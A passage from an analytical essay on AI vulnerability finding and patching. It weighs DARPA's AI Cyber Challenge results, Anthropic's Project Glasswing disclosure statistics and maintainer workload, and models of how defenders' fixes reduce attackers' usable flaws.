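The seven systems together found 54 of the 63 planted flaws and patched 43, according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). Some sources report that the systems found 77 percent (54 of 70) because DARPA originally put the number of planted flaws at 70. The organizers corrected the total to 63 after a recount, which raised the share to 86 percent. The 43 patched flaws are 68 percent of all those planted and 80 percent of those the systems found, although DARPA's announcement describes 68 percent as the share of "the vulnerabilities identified" that the teams patched.

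In the semifinal a year earlier, the teams had found 37 percent of the planted flaws and patched 25 percent. The rise was only partly due to technical progress. The teams had far more credit for using AI models in the final, and the organizers had changed a rule that limited systems that were good at patching. In the semifinal, a patch counted only if the system had triggered the flaw itself. For the final, the organizers tested each patch against the crashing inputs from every team.

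The totals of 54 and 43 also combine the results of seven systems. Atlantis found 43 flaws, including some real ones that nobody had planted, and correctly patched 31. *All You Need Is A Fuzzing Brain* (Sheng, Woodcock and colleagues, 2025) reports that the fourth-placed system found 28 and patched 14. A defender who ran only the best system would therefore have missed at least 20 of the 63 planted flaws.

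DARPA reports that teams took 45 minutes on average to submit a patch and spent about $152 per competition task. It does not define a task, and $152 is clearly not the cost of repairing a flaw. Team Atlanta spent about $103,300 on computing and language models during the final, or roughly $3,300 for each correct patch. The $3,300 covers everything the system did, including searches that found nothing, but not the two years its builders spent on it. It is still within the range of bug bounties, which DARPA puts at hundreds to hundreds of thousands of dollars and which normally pay only for finding a flaw, not repairing it.

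### What separated the teams

The table gives each team's points for the three largest categories. The final scores also include points for judging static-analysis warnings.

| Team | Proofs of vulnerability | Patches | Linked reports | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team Atlanta | 79.6 | 171.0 | 136.2 | 392.8 |
| Trail of Bits | 52.4 | 100.9 | 65.1 | 219.4 |
| Theori | 54.3 | 101.6 | 49.8 | 210.7 |
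| All You Need Is A Fuzzing Brain | 52.3 | 68.8 | 26.4 | 153.7 |
| Shellphish | 47.8 | 54.3 | 25.3 | 135.9 |
| 42-b3yond-6ug | 70.1 | 14.2 | 11.0 | 105.0 |
| Lacrosse | 1.5 | 4.9 | 3.2 | 9.6 |

The team 42-b3yond-6ug came second in discovery but sixth overall, because it lost most of its patch points to an error in its submission code. Such problems were common, and Zhang, Park and colleagues attribute most of the gap between the teams to whether their systems kept running. Trail of Bits and Theori were competitive early on but stopped scoring partway through, probably after Wireshark's compiled files, which take up about a terabyte, filled their disks. Lacrosse's main scheduling computer ran out of memory, and its system produced little afterward except more than 1,200 proofs of a single flaw. Even Atlantis silently failed on every task involving Apache POI, a Java library for reading Microsoft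 Office files.

Accuracy also affected the rankings. Theori would have finished second, but only 32 percent of its patches were correct, and the resulting penalty dropped it to third.

The tasks were often not very hard. Ordinary fuzzing could find about half of the planted flaws, and a simple patching agent could repair about half when the researchers gave it the crashing input. Zhang, Park and colleagues estimate that a system that reliably applied only these standard techniques would have placed in the top three. The ranking is therefore a poor guide to which techniques work best. The estimate is encouraging for defenders in one respect, because reliability is an engineering problem that organizations already know how to work on.

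Incorrect patches are a more serious problem. Claude Code, a general coding agent the researchers tested separately, produced 53 patches that passed every automatic check, but when experts read them, they found that 20 were wrong. Some hid the symptom, for example by limiting how many times a loop could run instead of correcting the mistake that made it endless. Others changed what the program did: one patch to an image library stopped a crash but produced the wrong colors at the edges of pictures. The most reliable contest systems did better, but 16 percent of Atlantis's patches and 21 percent of those from Trail of Bits were still wrong. Diecks reports in *From AIxCC to OpenSSF* that in a later review of 630 AI-generated patches, 20 to 40 percent were wrong despite passing all the automatic checks. A person therefore still has to read each patch.

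### Real flaws and real maintainers

The systems also found flaws that nobody had planted. DARPA announced 18 of these, with patches for 11. Zhang, Park and colleagues later counted 25 flaws and 12 patches. Woeste's *Hack to the Future* reports that the security company Ada Logics reproduced 27 issues before contacting any maintainers.

Many of these flaws would have been of limited use to an attacker. Fourteen of the 25 listed by Zhang, Park and colleagues made a Java program run out of memory or stack space, which normally only crashes it. Some maintainers did not regard such findings as security problems. Apache POI's developers tell users in the documentation to expect any kind of error when they process documents, so they do not promise to prevent flaws that only cause an error. Maintainers had fixed some of the other issues before the reports arrived, and Google's OSS-Fuzz service,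 which continuously fuzzes more than 1,000 open-source projects, had already found one that was still unfixed.

After the final, DARPA offered another $1.4 million to finalists who used their systems on important real software. Cybersecurity Dive reports that by the time this phase ended in March 2026, the teams had found 83 vulnerabilities in more than 30 projects, including Android, Linux and the database engine SQLite, and had earned $830,000. They first had to adapt their systems, for example to produce reports that maintainers could read instead of results for a scoring program. Trail of Bits built a new system to examine medical devices, whose software is usually available only as machine code.

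Maintainers had reason to be wary of the teams' reports, because a flood of unconfirmed AI-written reports had already led curl to close its bug bounty program, but the reports fared fairly well. Woeste writes that the Fuzzing Brain team found 62 vulnerabilities in 26 projects, of which maintainers confirmed 43 and patched 36. Team Atlanta found 25 in 16 projects, and maintainers had fixed nine and confirmed eight more. Maintainers had accepted a little over two-thirds of each team's findings, and some of the rest may still have been waiting for an answer. Their acceptance is better evidence of defensive value than the contest scores, because a maintainer who fixes a flaw has decided that it was real and worth the effort.

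### A contest without attackers

In BountyBench, patching agents were told what the flaw was, while AIxCC required systems to do everything from finding the flaw to testing the patch. The success of the AIxCC systems reduces the work defenders must do to find flaws and write repairs. Attackers also benefit from easier searching but have little use for a program that repairs the target. The National Academies worry that defenders have more left to do than attackers once an AI model has finished, and AIxCC showed that machines can do some of that remaining work.

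But the contest measured only the defender's side. In the terms introduced earlier, it is evidence that *d* fell, but it does not measure *a*. Nobody tested how many of the crashing inputs could become exploits or what that would cost, and nobody tried to get around the finished patches. Zhang, Park and colleagues suggest that a future contest could let systems attack their competitors' patches, which would show how much the incorrect ones matter in practice.

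The average of 45 minutes also counts only the time until a system submitted its patch. It leaves out the time for maintainers to review the patch and for users to install it, so it doesn't measure how long an attacker has to exploit the flaw.

The organizers could score the contest exactly because they knew how many flaws they had planted, so the 86 percent does not carry over to real software, where the total is unknown. The contest's programs also came with harnesses, small programs that feed test inputs to a particular part of the code, and the organizers excluded five projects without harnesses from the scoring. In much real software, someone would have to write a harness before a system like Atlantis could start. Even together, the systems left 20 of the 63 planted flaws unpatched in 2025.

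### Systems that anyone can run

DARPA required all seven finalists to release their systems as open-source software. Four did so on the day of the results, and DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* scheduled the other three for release by August 24, 2025. The aim was to help the many open-source projects that could not afford a commercial equivalent, but the release also made the systems available to attackers.

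At first, neither attackers nor defenders could do much with the seven systems. More than six months later, Chin and colleagues found all seven "largely unusable outside their original teams," mainly because they depended on a cloud setup that the organizers had since shut down. Atlantis alone needed more than 20 virtual machines. But Chin and colleagues needed only about one to four working days each to adapt three of Atlantis's bug-finding components, which they ran on a single computer with a limit of $50 in model fees per project. They found ten previously unknown bugs in eight projects, and by March 2026 maintainers had fixed three and confirmed one. The researchers then published their framework, which makes this work easier for the next user.

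Atlantis's bug-finding components can be moved without its patching agents, so the two are easy to separate. An attacker could run only the bug-finding components on any compatible open-source project and keep the results private. Zhang, Park and colleagues acknowledge that someone could adapt the systems to generate exploits, or use the crashing inputs from the contest before users have received patches. They defend the release by arguing that the systems also repair flaws, which lets defenders act before attackers do.

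That argument is convincing for projects such as curl, where somebody runs the tools and maintainers respond, but it is weaker where defenders are slow to start. When Cybersecurity Dive interviewed Theori researcher Tyler Nighswander, the company had signed agreements with fewer than five critical infrastructure operators. Nighswander said that some operators wanted to use AI to find flaws but could not get the necessary permissions. An attacker can run the released systems on the open-source code inside those operators' equipment without permission.

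## What happened when defenders got the strongest models first?

DARPA released the contest systems to attackers and defenders at the same time. A company that runs a model on its own servers can give defenders access first, because it decides who may use the model. Google did this with Big Sleep, an AI agent that its DeepMind and Project Zero security teams built to look for vulnerabilities. In November 2024, Google announced that Big Sleep had found a memory error in a development version of SQLite. The developers fixed it the day they received the report, before it reached an official release, so it never put ordinary users at risk.

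Later models found far more flaws. By February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had found more than 500 previously unknown, high-severity flaws in open-source libraries, according to Axios' *Anthropic's new model is a pro at finding security flaws* (2026). In April, Anthropic started Project Glasswing, which gave selected organizations its stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, so they could fix important software before attackers had anything comparable. In the launch announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free use of the model and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups. OpenAI's similar offering, Daybreak, gives defenders access to GPT-5.5-Cyber for specialized tasks.

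Open-source maintainers had reason to expect help with fixing flaws as well as finding them. In *Introducing Project Glasswing*, Jim Zemlin, who heads the Linux Foundation, one of the launch partners, predicted that tools that do both could "dramatically reduce the security burden on maintainers" (Zemlin, 2026).

Glasswing has two parts, which produce separate statistics. In one, partners such as Microsoft and Cisco search their own software and choose what to reveal about the results. In the other, Anthropic scans open-source projects and publishes a count for each stage of the work.

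### From scan to published flaw

Suppose Anthropic scans the message program described earlier, and the model flags the missing length check as a candidate. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a candidate as any distinct crash or suspected vulnerability that the model produces, so the candidate count includes wrong guesses. One of six outside security firms then triages the candidate by reproducing it, deciding whether it is real and judging how serious it is. If the flaw is real and still unfixed, the firm reports it to the program's maintainers, who write and release a patch. Anthropic publishes the details after a waiting period that gives users time to update.

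Until then, outsiders see only an entry in a public ledger. The entry contains a hash, a string of characters that a program computes from the description of the flaw. Nobody can recover the description from the hash, but once Anthropic publishes the description, anyone can recompute the hash and confirm that the text hasn't changed.

Some findings skip the outside review and go straight to the maintainers, often because the maintainers asked for them.

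In May, in an update also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic reported that the model had found 23,019 candidate flaws in more than 1,000 open-source projects. The model rated 6,202 of them as high or critical severity, the top two of four grades. Reviewers had assessed 1,752 of these and confirmed 1,587 (90.6 percent) as real, but only 1,094 (62.4 percent) as high or critical. Anthropic estimated that it had reported 530 high or critical flaws to maintainers, who had patched 75. Another 827 confirmed flaws of the same severity had not yet been reported.

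The table compares figures from May with those from November 2, which Anthropic (2026) gives on its disclosure dashboard. The May totals for reports and patches come from *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (2026), a post to a security mailing list by Alan Coopersmith, an engineer at Oracle. The May ledger count comes from *Observations on Anthropic’s Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger* by Patrick Garrity, a researcher at VulnCheck, which sells information about vulnerabilities.

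| Stage | May 2026 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Candidates that reviewers assessed | 1,752 (only those the model rated high or critical) | 6,376 |
| Candidates that reviewers confirmed | 1,587 (90.6%) | 6,009 (94.2%) |
| Reports to maintainers, with or without review | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patches that Anthropic knows of | 97 | 629 |
| Ledger entries marked fixed | 27 | 217 |

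The backlog grew between the two dates. The model added almost 15,000 candidates, while reports to maintainers rose by about 3,500. Of the 6,009 findings that reviewers had confirmed by November, only 1,862 had reached maintainers as reviewed reports. Some of the others duplicated earlier reports, but Anthropic acknowledges that many confirmed bugs are waiting because it lacks the capacity to report them.

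### Why the totals cannot be divided

The numbers reported in October were much larger. Glasswing partners had found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July, and Anthropic's own open-source scanning had found another 5,500 by October, according to Claims Journal's *Anthropic Opens Its Most Powerful AI Models to More Security Teams* (2026). The 129,000 comes from a survey of a limited number of partners, and Anthropic expects the true impact to be at least five times higher. Todd notes in *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part* that fewer than half of the surveyed partners disclosed how many of these flaws they had patched, so the survey gives no repair rate.

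A month later, VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) compared the 37,966 findings with the 217 that the ledger marked as fixed and called the result "a staggering failure." Those numbers give a repair rate of 0.6 percent, but the 37,966 are candidates, most of which nobody has checked. Maintainers had received reports on only 5,087, so they can hardly be blamed for not fixing the rest. Dividing 217 by 129,000 would make even less sense, because the 129,000 flaws are the partners' own findings, which the ledger doesn't track. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), a German comparison of VulnCheck's audit with Anthropic's dashboard, makes the same point about flaws that companies such as Microsoft quietly fix in their own products. It concludes that some of the criticism holds up and some rests on a misreading.

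The 217 is also lower than Anthropic's own count of 629 patches. Timing may explain the difference, since Anthropic usually waits about 45 days after a patch before revealing the details of a flaw, and the ledger may not mark a finding as fixed until then. The two counts also grew at different rates. Between September and November, VulnCheck's count of fixes in the ledger rose by 15, from 202 to 217. Over roughly the same period, the dashboard's count of patches rose by 208, from 421 to 629.

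Shostack + Friends Blog's *Vulnerability Finding* misread the May figures too. It divided 3,900 by 23,019 and concluded that only about 17 percent of the model's findings were real. But the 3,900 was Anthropic's forecast of how many of the 6,202 top-rated candidates would prove both real and of high or critical severity. It excluded real flaws of lower severity and the 16,817 candidates that the model had rated medium or low.

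The fairest repair rate from these figures is 629 patches for 5,087 reports, or about 12 percent. This is a rough guide, because many of the reports were recent and some did not describe real vulnerabilities. In May Anthropic gave three reasons for the small number of patches: most reports were less than 90 days old, some maintainers fixed flaws without announcing it, and the people making the repairs were overloaded. The first reason has since weakened, because even if all 629 patches had gone to flaws Anthropic reported by May 22, about 60 percent of those early reports would still have had no known patch more than five months later.

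### Owners fixing their own code

Organizations that searched their own code seem to have fixed flaws much faster. According to Anthropic, Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in version 150 of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found in version 148 with Opus 4.6. The network company Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs in its most important systems, 400 of them of high or critical severity, and judged the model's false-alarm rate better than that of human testers. Palo Alto Networks' latest release included more than five times as many patches as usual.

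Anthropic also sells a code scanner called Claude Security, which became available to business customers in the spring. A customer chooses a collection of code, and the model reads it, following data from one file to another. According to Anthropic's *Claude Security is now in public beta*, each finding comes with an explanation, the model's confidence that the flaw is real, its severity, steps to reproduce it and instructions for a patch. In the first three weeks, customers used Claude Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities.

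That is over three times as many patches as Anthropic had recorded for its open-source reports by November, even though the customers were using a weaker model than Mythos Preview. Anthropic attributes the difference largely to ownership. A company that scans its own code can assign an employee to fix a flaw the same day, while an open-source flaw usually has to wait for a volunteer, who learns about it from a stranger's confidential report.

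The comparison has weaknesses. As Shostack + Friends Blog points out, Anthropic didn't say how many flaws the customers found, so 2,100 could be nearly all of them or a small fraction. The customers may have already known about some of the flaws and put off fixing them. It also isn't clear how severe the flaws were. The figures for Mozilla and the other partners come from organizations that chose to share good results.

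Open-source software isn't always slow to repair. The speed probably depends more on whether the people who receive a finding have the time and authority to fix it. Mozilla pays people to work on Firefox, which is open source, and a company maintains wolfSSL, an open-source cryptography library used by billions of devices. Mythos Preview found a flaw in wolfSSL that would have let an attacker forge the certificates that browsers and other programs use to check a website's identity, and so run a convincing copy of a bank's site. The maintainers patched it, and Anthropic's public list of CVE entries now includes 13 for wolfSSL.

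In August 2026 Anthropic began running Claude Security's scans on Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview. According to Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026), customers receive the findings and suggested patches but can't give the model instructions, such as asking it for an exploit. A person must approve every patch. This gives the strongest vulnerability search to organizations that can act on the results, but it doesn't help volunteers who have no time to do so.

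### What outsiders can check

The security writer Bruce Schneier was skeptical from early on. In June he wrote in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026) that Anthropic was finding many vulnerabilities, some dangerous, but that almost none had patches and that something about the data seemed "fishy." His main complaint was that Anthropic withheld the details and expected the public to trust it. He also denied, without offering measurements, that Mythos Preview was better than other models at finding vulnerabilities. Epoch AI's review gives this claim some support, since it found weaker evidence for a jump in finding vulnerabilities than in writing exploits.

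Anthropic says it keeps the details of unpatched flaws secret because describing them would put users of the affected software at risk. This is reasonable, and the hashes in the ledger are a partial answer to Schneier because they prevent Anthropic from quietly rewriting a finding later. But a hash can't show that a flaw is real or that it matters. Outsiders can check that only after Anthropic publishes the details, and there is no public ledger for the 129,000 flaws that partners found.

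Anthropic's published findings suggest that the model exaggerates how serious flaws are. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, found that the model put 91.5 percent of the flaws rated by both it and the maintainers in the top two grades, while the maintainers put only 51.3 percent there. Anthropic replies on its dashboard that maintainers apply project-specific rules that the model doesn't see. For example, a flaw in a function that no outsider can reach may look critical to someone who reads only the code. The outside security firms agreed with the model's exact grade in 88 percent of 1,868 cases, so they may be making some of the same mistakes.

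### Duplicates and false alarms

VulnCheck's November audit found that duplicates in the ledger, which Anthropic defines as findings that turned out to be the same bug as another of its own findings, had risen from two to more than 1,600 in two months. Garrity took the increase as confirmation of an earlier warning that other people would discover the same flaws if Anthropic held on to its findings for too long. But if someone else had already reported a flaw, Anthropic marks the entry as withdrawn, not as a duplicate, and 419 entries had been withdrawn for this and other reasons. By September, maintainers had patched 18 of the published flaws before Anthropic reported them, which is better evidence for Garrity's warning.

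Anthropic's definition answers Garrity's argument, but Anthropic had already sent many of the duplicates to maintainers, some of whom had probably read about the same bug more than once. In October Anthropic said it had sent nearly 5,000 unreviewed reports to maintainers who wanted everything at once. By November its dashboard showed only 3,225, because Anthropic had stopped counting duplicates and some withdrawn findings.

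VulnCheck also found it odd that the share of findings confirmed as real had risen to 94.2 percent while duplicates and withdrawals accumulated. Both can be true because the security firms count a bug as real even if somebody has already reported it or the maintainer will never fix it. The 94.2 percent is therefore a poor measure of how useful the reports are to maintainers. Anthropic itself considers the number of patches more reliable, though slower to reflect progress.

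### Moving the checking to maintainers

On October 8, Anthropic introduced a free service called OSS Scanner, which regularly scans open-source projects that sign up. By then the company had found more than 29,000 candidate vulnerabilities but had reviewed only about 6,000, according to *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026). OSS Scanner avoids this delay by sending the model's reports directly to projects, without anyone at Anthropic or a security firm reading them first.

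KIberblick's *OSS Scanner* (2026) argues that Anthropic's service solves the company's own problem by moving triage to maintainers, and that whether it helps them depends on how much time they have. Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* (2026) partly accepts this, describing the service as optional and meant for projects that can already keep up with verified reports of high or critical severity. For such a project, an early report of a real flaw may be worth a few false alarms.

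The curl project shows how much work checking these reports can involve. In May its maintainer, Daniel Stenberg, wrote that Mythos had reported five vulnerabilities in the program, of which one was real. Three were false alarms, and one was an ordinary bug. By November Stenberg had received 45 reports from Anthropic, according to *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026). Of the 34 in Stenberg's tally, 19 were not vulnerabilities, six were low-severity vulnerabilities, and nine still awaited a decision. If each report takes three hours to check, 34 reports take more than 100 hours.

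This is far below the 94.2 percent that the security firms confirmed, but the two figures may cover different kinds of reports. VulnCheck links curl's reports to OSS Scanner, whose findings nobody reviews beforehand. New flaws are also unusually hard to find in curl, because people and automated tools have searched it for years. Anthropic had not responded to Poireault's request for comment when the article appeared.

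Money can relieve some of the pressure. Anthropic has set up a fund with $35 million in credits for organizations that patch open-source software or automate that work, and it supports a program that helps maintainers sort through bug reports. But the credits only cover the use of Anthropic's models, so they don't fund maintainers' time. A model can draft a patch and filter out some false alarms, but a person still has to review the patch, as in the AI Cyber Challenge.

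### Why some findings became repairs

Where findings led quickly to repairs, as at Mozilla and among Claude Security's customers, the organization that ran the search could usually also change the code and release the fix. It could decide how much to scan, and could stop when its developers fell behind. Open-source maintainers had less control over the pace. By November Anthropic had sent them an average of seven or eight reports per project, but curl had received 45. Several maintainers had asked Anthropic to slow down so they could design patches.

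As in the earlier cost example, a defender who spends little on searching for vulnerabilities gains little when a model makes the search cheaper. A volunteer project that never paid anyone to search saves no money, and it now has reports to read. Its software may become safer, but only if somebody does the extra work. A company with a large security team gains much more from the same model because it already pays for the search and has developers ready to make repairs.

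Searching for flaws before a release also helps. The developers had to fix the SQLite flaw that Big Sleep found only once, and users didn't have to do anything. SecurityBrief US reports that many Glasswing partners now use Mythos Preview to check software before they ship it. A flaw caught then never becomes an N-day, because there are no installed copies to update. Most of the candidate flaws in open-source software, however, are in code that people already use.

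None of the published figures measures exposure directly. Measuring it would require knowing how many machines still run the vulnerable code, and Anthropic notes that its patch count doesn't show how widely users have installed the patches. In October, when it announced a broader program to support defenders, Anthropic (2026) conceded that Glasswing had not yet reduced cyber risk enough.

Anthropic had not reported roughly 33,000 of the candidates by November, so the scan had not made users any safer from the flaws among them. Many of these candidates may be false alarms or too minor to matter. In June, Garrity estimated that the backlog, then smaller, would take about 2.4 years to clear at the pace of the first two months, and warned that attackers might find and use some of the same flaws before then.

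## Does a flaw found by a defender cost an attacker one?

When a defender finds and fixes a flaw, an attacker loses something only if the attacker had already found it or would have found it later. Suppose the maintainers of the message program add the missing length check. An intruder who was relying on that flaw has to find another, but one who was using a different flaw, perhaps in the code that checks passwords, can carry on. The value of fixing the flaws found through Project Glasswing therefore depends partly on how many of them attackers would also have found.

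### Can a program run out of flaws?

Security researchers were arguing about this long before AI could search code. In 2004 Rescorla, in *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, doubted that finding flaws did any measurable good (a journal version followed in 2005). Rescorla considered a researcher who is the first to discover a flaw and can either report it or keep quiet. Reporting it leads to a patch and a public announcement, which also alerts attackers, who then break into unpatched machines. Keeping quiet does users no harm if nobody else ever finds the flaw. If an attacker does find it, users suffer secret attacks until the flaw becomes public, and then the attacks that follow any public announcement.

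Let *p* be the chance that an attacker rediscovers the flaw, *S* the cost of the secret attacks and *P* the cost of the public ones. Reporting is better for users only if *p* × (*S* + *P*) exceeds *P*. If the public attacks would cost $10 million and the secret ones $2 million, *p* has to be above 83 percent. Rescorla assumed that every rediscovery is made by an attacker, which biases the calculation toward reporting. But the calculation assumes that no attacker already has the flaw. If one does, a report can end attacks already under way.

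The size of *p* depends on how many flaws there are. If people eventually find 40 of a program's 50 flaws, somebody else would probably have found any particular one. If they find 40 of 50,000, a second discovery of the same flaw is very unlikely. Rescorla reasoned that if flaws were running out, new ones should turn up less and less often, and looked for such a decline in a US government database. For four operating systems, including Windows NT 4.0 and Solaris 2.5.1, the rate of discovery showed no clear decline. When Rescorla grouped flaws by the year they entered the software, from 1997 to 2000, only those from 1999 showed a clear decline.

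Rescorla concluded that the data could not rule out a constant rate of discovery, which would mean that the supply of flaws was practically endless. But the data could not rule out a decline either. Each of the four systems had only 39 to 111 known flaws, and the estimated trend was downward in three of them.

In *Milk or Wine* (2006), Ozment and Schechter answered with more precise data on a single system, OpenBSD. Its developers had long prioritized finding flaws, and their public record of every code change showed when each flaw had entered. Over seven and a half years, people reported 140 flaws, of which 87 had been in the code since the start of the study. Reports of these original flaws fell from 58 in the first half of the period to 28 in the second, a statistically significant drop. Ozment and Schechter also tried seven statistical models of how flaws run out. The only one that fitted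 acceptably implied that people had found 67.6 percent of the original flaws, which would leave about 42.

So flaws can become scarcer, at least in a system whose developers keep looking for them and leave most of the code alone (at least 61 percent of the lines hadn't changed by the end of the study). The decline was slow, however, and half of the original flaws reported had stayed hidden for at least 2.6 years. In *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, Shi, Zou and colleagues later extended the work to 22 years of OpenBSD and nine years of Firefox. They found that both had become more secure, although newer code was not necessarily safer than older code.

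The main weakness of this evidence is that nobody knows how hard people were searching. Ozment and Schechter acknowledged that vulnerability reports don't record how many people examined the software, for how long or with what skill, so a fall in reports could just mean that people had lost interest. The reverse happened with OpenSSL, a cryptography library. After a serious flaw called Heartbleed drew attention to the project in 2014, its developers found and fixed 91 vulnerabilities by the end of 2016. *The Impact of a Major Security Event on an Open Source Project* (2020) concludes that having few known vulnerabilities may only mean that a project makes little effort to find them.

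### How often two searchers find the same flaw

Rescorla assumed that researchers look at different parts of a program, so their findings are mostly independent. On a mailing list in June 2004, Thor Lancelot Simon objected that "a lot of experience tells me very much the opposite." Rescorla replied that the question was open and had not been studied enough. Ozment later found strong anecdotal evidence that people working independently do find the same flaws. In the best-known case, Heartbleed had been in OpenSSL for years when a Google researcher and a Finnish company found it within days of each other.

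Two studies published in 2017 tried to measure the overlap, the share of flaws found by one side that the other side has also found. Ablon and Bogart (2017), in the RAND Corporation report *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, obtained data on a private stock of more than 200 exploits for zero-day vulnerabilities that a group of vulnerability researchers had collected between 2002 and 2016. They then checked which of the underlying flaws outsiders had also discovered and disclosed. In one year, outsiders disclosed about 5.7 percent of the flaws in such a stock. The exploits had an average life of 6.9 years, but about a quarter lasted less than a year and a half and another quarter lasted more than nine and a half years.

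The blogger hboeck objected that nobody can know how often outsiders find these flaws without seeing every group's secret discoveries. The objection is correct, since a foreign intelligence agency could have secretly known about half of them. But only public disclosures matter for whether defenders' work deprives attackers of flaws, because if two attackers secretly hold the same flaw, nobody patches it and neither loses it.

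In *Taking Stock*, Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017) instead used defenders' records, the developers' own databases, to count how many serious flaws had at least two independent discoverers.

| Software | Period | Serious flaws | With two or more discoverers | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome | 2009–2017 | 1,798 | 195 | 10.8% |
| Android | 2015–2016 | 352 | 77 | 21.9% |
| Firefox | 2012–2016 | 472 | 66 | 14.0% |
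| OpenSSL | 2014–2016 | 57 | 2 | 3.5% |
| All four | 2009–2017 | 2,679 | 340 | 12.7% |

These rates are probably too low. Once a patch is public, people have little reason to report the same flaw again, so later rediscoveries mostly go uncounted. People who want to exploit a flaw don't report it. Some records are also incomplete. OpenSSL's list, for example, credits only one of the two discoverers of Heartbleed. But some second discoveries were not fully independent, because researchers follow one another's work and search where someone has just found a flaw. More than 60 percent of the rediscoveries in Chrome and Android came within a month of the first report.

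The gap between the two studies is widest over short periods. Ablon and Bogart found an overlap of less than 1 percent within 90 days, while Herr and colleagues found 9.5 percent for Chrome and 20.2 percent for Android within three months. Herr and colleagues attribute most of the gap to differences in data and method. The flaws in the RAND study came from one group that wanted working exploits, and about 60 percent of them were in closed-source software, mostly Microsoft's. The flaws in Chrome, Android, Firefox and OpenSSL were in open-source code, and some may not have been exploitable. A group that plans to keep a flaw secret also has reason to prefer one that others are unlikely to find. The RAND figure is therefore probably closer to the overlap between defenders and a skilled government attacker, while the higher figures are probably closer to the overlap among people who search popular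 open-source programs for rewards.

How often a flaw is found more than once also varies with its severity. The bug bounty company Bugcrowd told Herr and colleagues that it received duplicate reports for 16.9 percent of its most severe flaws but 28.1 percent of those one grade lower. The software's maturity may also affect the overlap. Threatpost's *Zero-Day Market Economics Favor Incentives for Defensive Tools* describes a simulation, presented by Katie Moussouris of the bounty company HackerOne, in which attackers and defenders shared 9 percent of their flaws in young software and only 0.8 percent in mature software. In the same simulation, better search tools used up attackers' stocks of flaws much faster than bounties did.

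### How many flaws attackers keep

All of these figures come from a time when people did most of the searching. A simple model shows how the overlap changes when both sides search more. Let *N* be the number of flaws in some body of software, *a* the chance that the attacker finds any given flaw, *d* the chance that the defender finds it, and *f* the share of the defender's finds that get fixed. (These letters are chances of discovery here, not the cost multipliers from the earlier example.) On average the attacker finds *N* × *a* flaws. If the two sides search independently, the defender has also found a share *d* of those and has fixed a share *f* × *d*. The attacker keeps the rest:

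*N* × *a* × (1 − *f* × *d*)

The table applies this to software with 1,000 flaws, with both sides equally good at finding them.

| Each side's chance of finding a flaw | Share of finds fixed | Attacker finds | Defender fixes, of these | Attacker keeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 100% | 20 | fewer than 1 | about 20 |
| 0.5 | 100% | 500 | 250 | 250 |
| 0.8 | 100% | 800 | 640 | 160 |
| 0.95 | 100% | 950 | about 902 | about 48 |
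| 0.8 | 10% | 800 | 64 | 736 |

In the same model, the attacker has found a share *a* of the flaws the defender fixes, so each repair takes an average of *a* flaws from the attacker. That average is close to one only when attackers are finding nearly everything. The defender has to fix 50 flaws to take away one when *a* is 0.02, but only five to take away four when *a* is 0.8.

If both sides have the same chance *p* of finding each of *N* flaws and the defender fixes everything it finds, the attacker is left with *N* × *p* × (1 − *p*) usable flaws. As search improves for both sides, this number rises until *p* reaches one half, then falls. If the defender fixes only a fraction *f* of the flaws it finds, the peak moves to *p* = 1/(2*f*). When *f* is less than one half, the peak would require a probability above 1, so better search always gives the attacker more usable flaws.

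This makes *f* as important as the quality of the search. The repair rate for Anthropic's open-source reports is roughly 12 percent so far, well below one half, though a company that repairs its own code quickly may be well above one half. Repair rates also overstate the benefit to defenders, because they count patches that many users haven't installed.

### Complications

The model's most doubtful assumption is that the two sides search independently. The attacker's loss depends on the chance that the defender has found the same flaws as the attacker, which can be higher or lower than *d*. Suppose each side finds 500 of the 1,000 flaws. The attacker keeps none after the repairs if both sides found the same 500, but may keep all 500 by deliberately searching where the defender has not.

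*Vulnerabilities and exploits*, a 2026 essay by Chauvin, who coauthored Epoch AI's review of Mythos Preview, describes both effects. Attackers and defenders who fuzz a program with the same harnesses tend to find the same flaws, so attackers choose parts of the program that nobody fuzzes, which they can identify from OSS-Fuzz's public reports. Chauvin expects an attacker and a defender who use the same AI model on the same code to find many of the same flaws, which would help the defender. There is little direct evidence on this yet. The duplicates in Anthropic's ledger don't provide any, because they are flaws that a single searcher found more than once.

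Flaws also differ in how hard they are to find. Suppose each side has a 0.9 chance of finding any one of 500 easy flaws and a 0.1 chance of finding any one of the other 500, which are hard. The average chance is still 0.5, but after repairs the attacker keeps 90 flaws, 45 easy and 45 hard, compared with 250 when every flaw is equally difficult to find. The attacker keeps fewer because both sides find most of the easy flaws, which makes the overlap much larger.

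Software also changes, so *N* does not stay fixed. Murphy and Stone (2025), in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, point out that new features and even security fixes can introduce vulnerabilities. They also cite work by Andrew Lohn, who expects AI to increase the number and complexity of products that need defending. If updates add 100 flaws a year and each side finds 80 percent of them, the attacker gains 16 usable flaws a year when the defender fixes every flaw it finds, but about 74 when the defender fixes only a tenth of them. Searching new code before its release makes it easier to keep the attacker's gain near 16.

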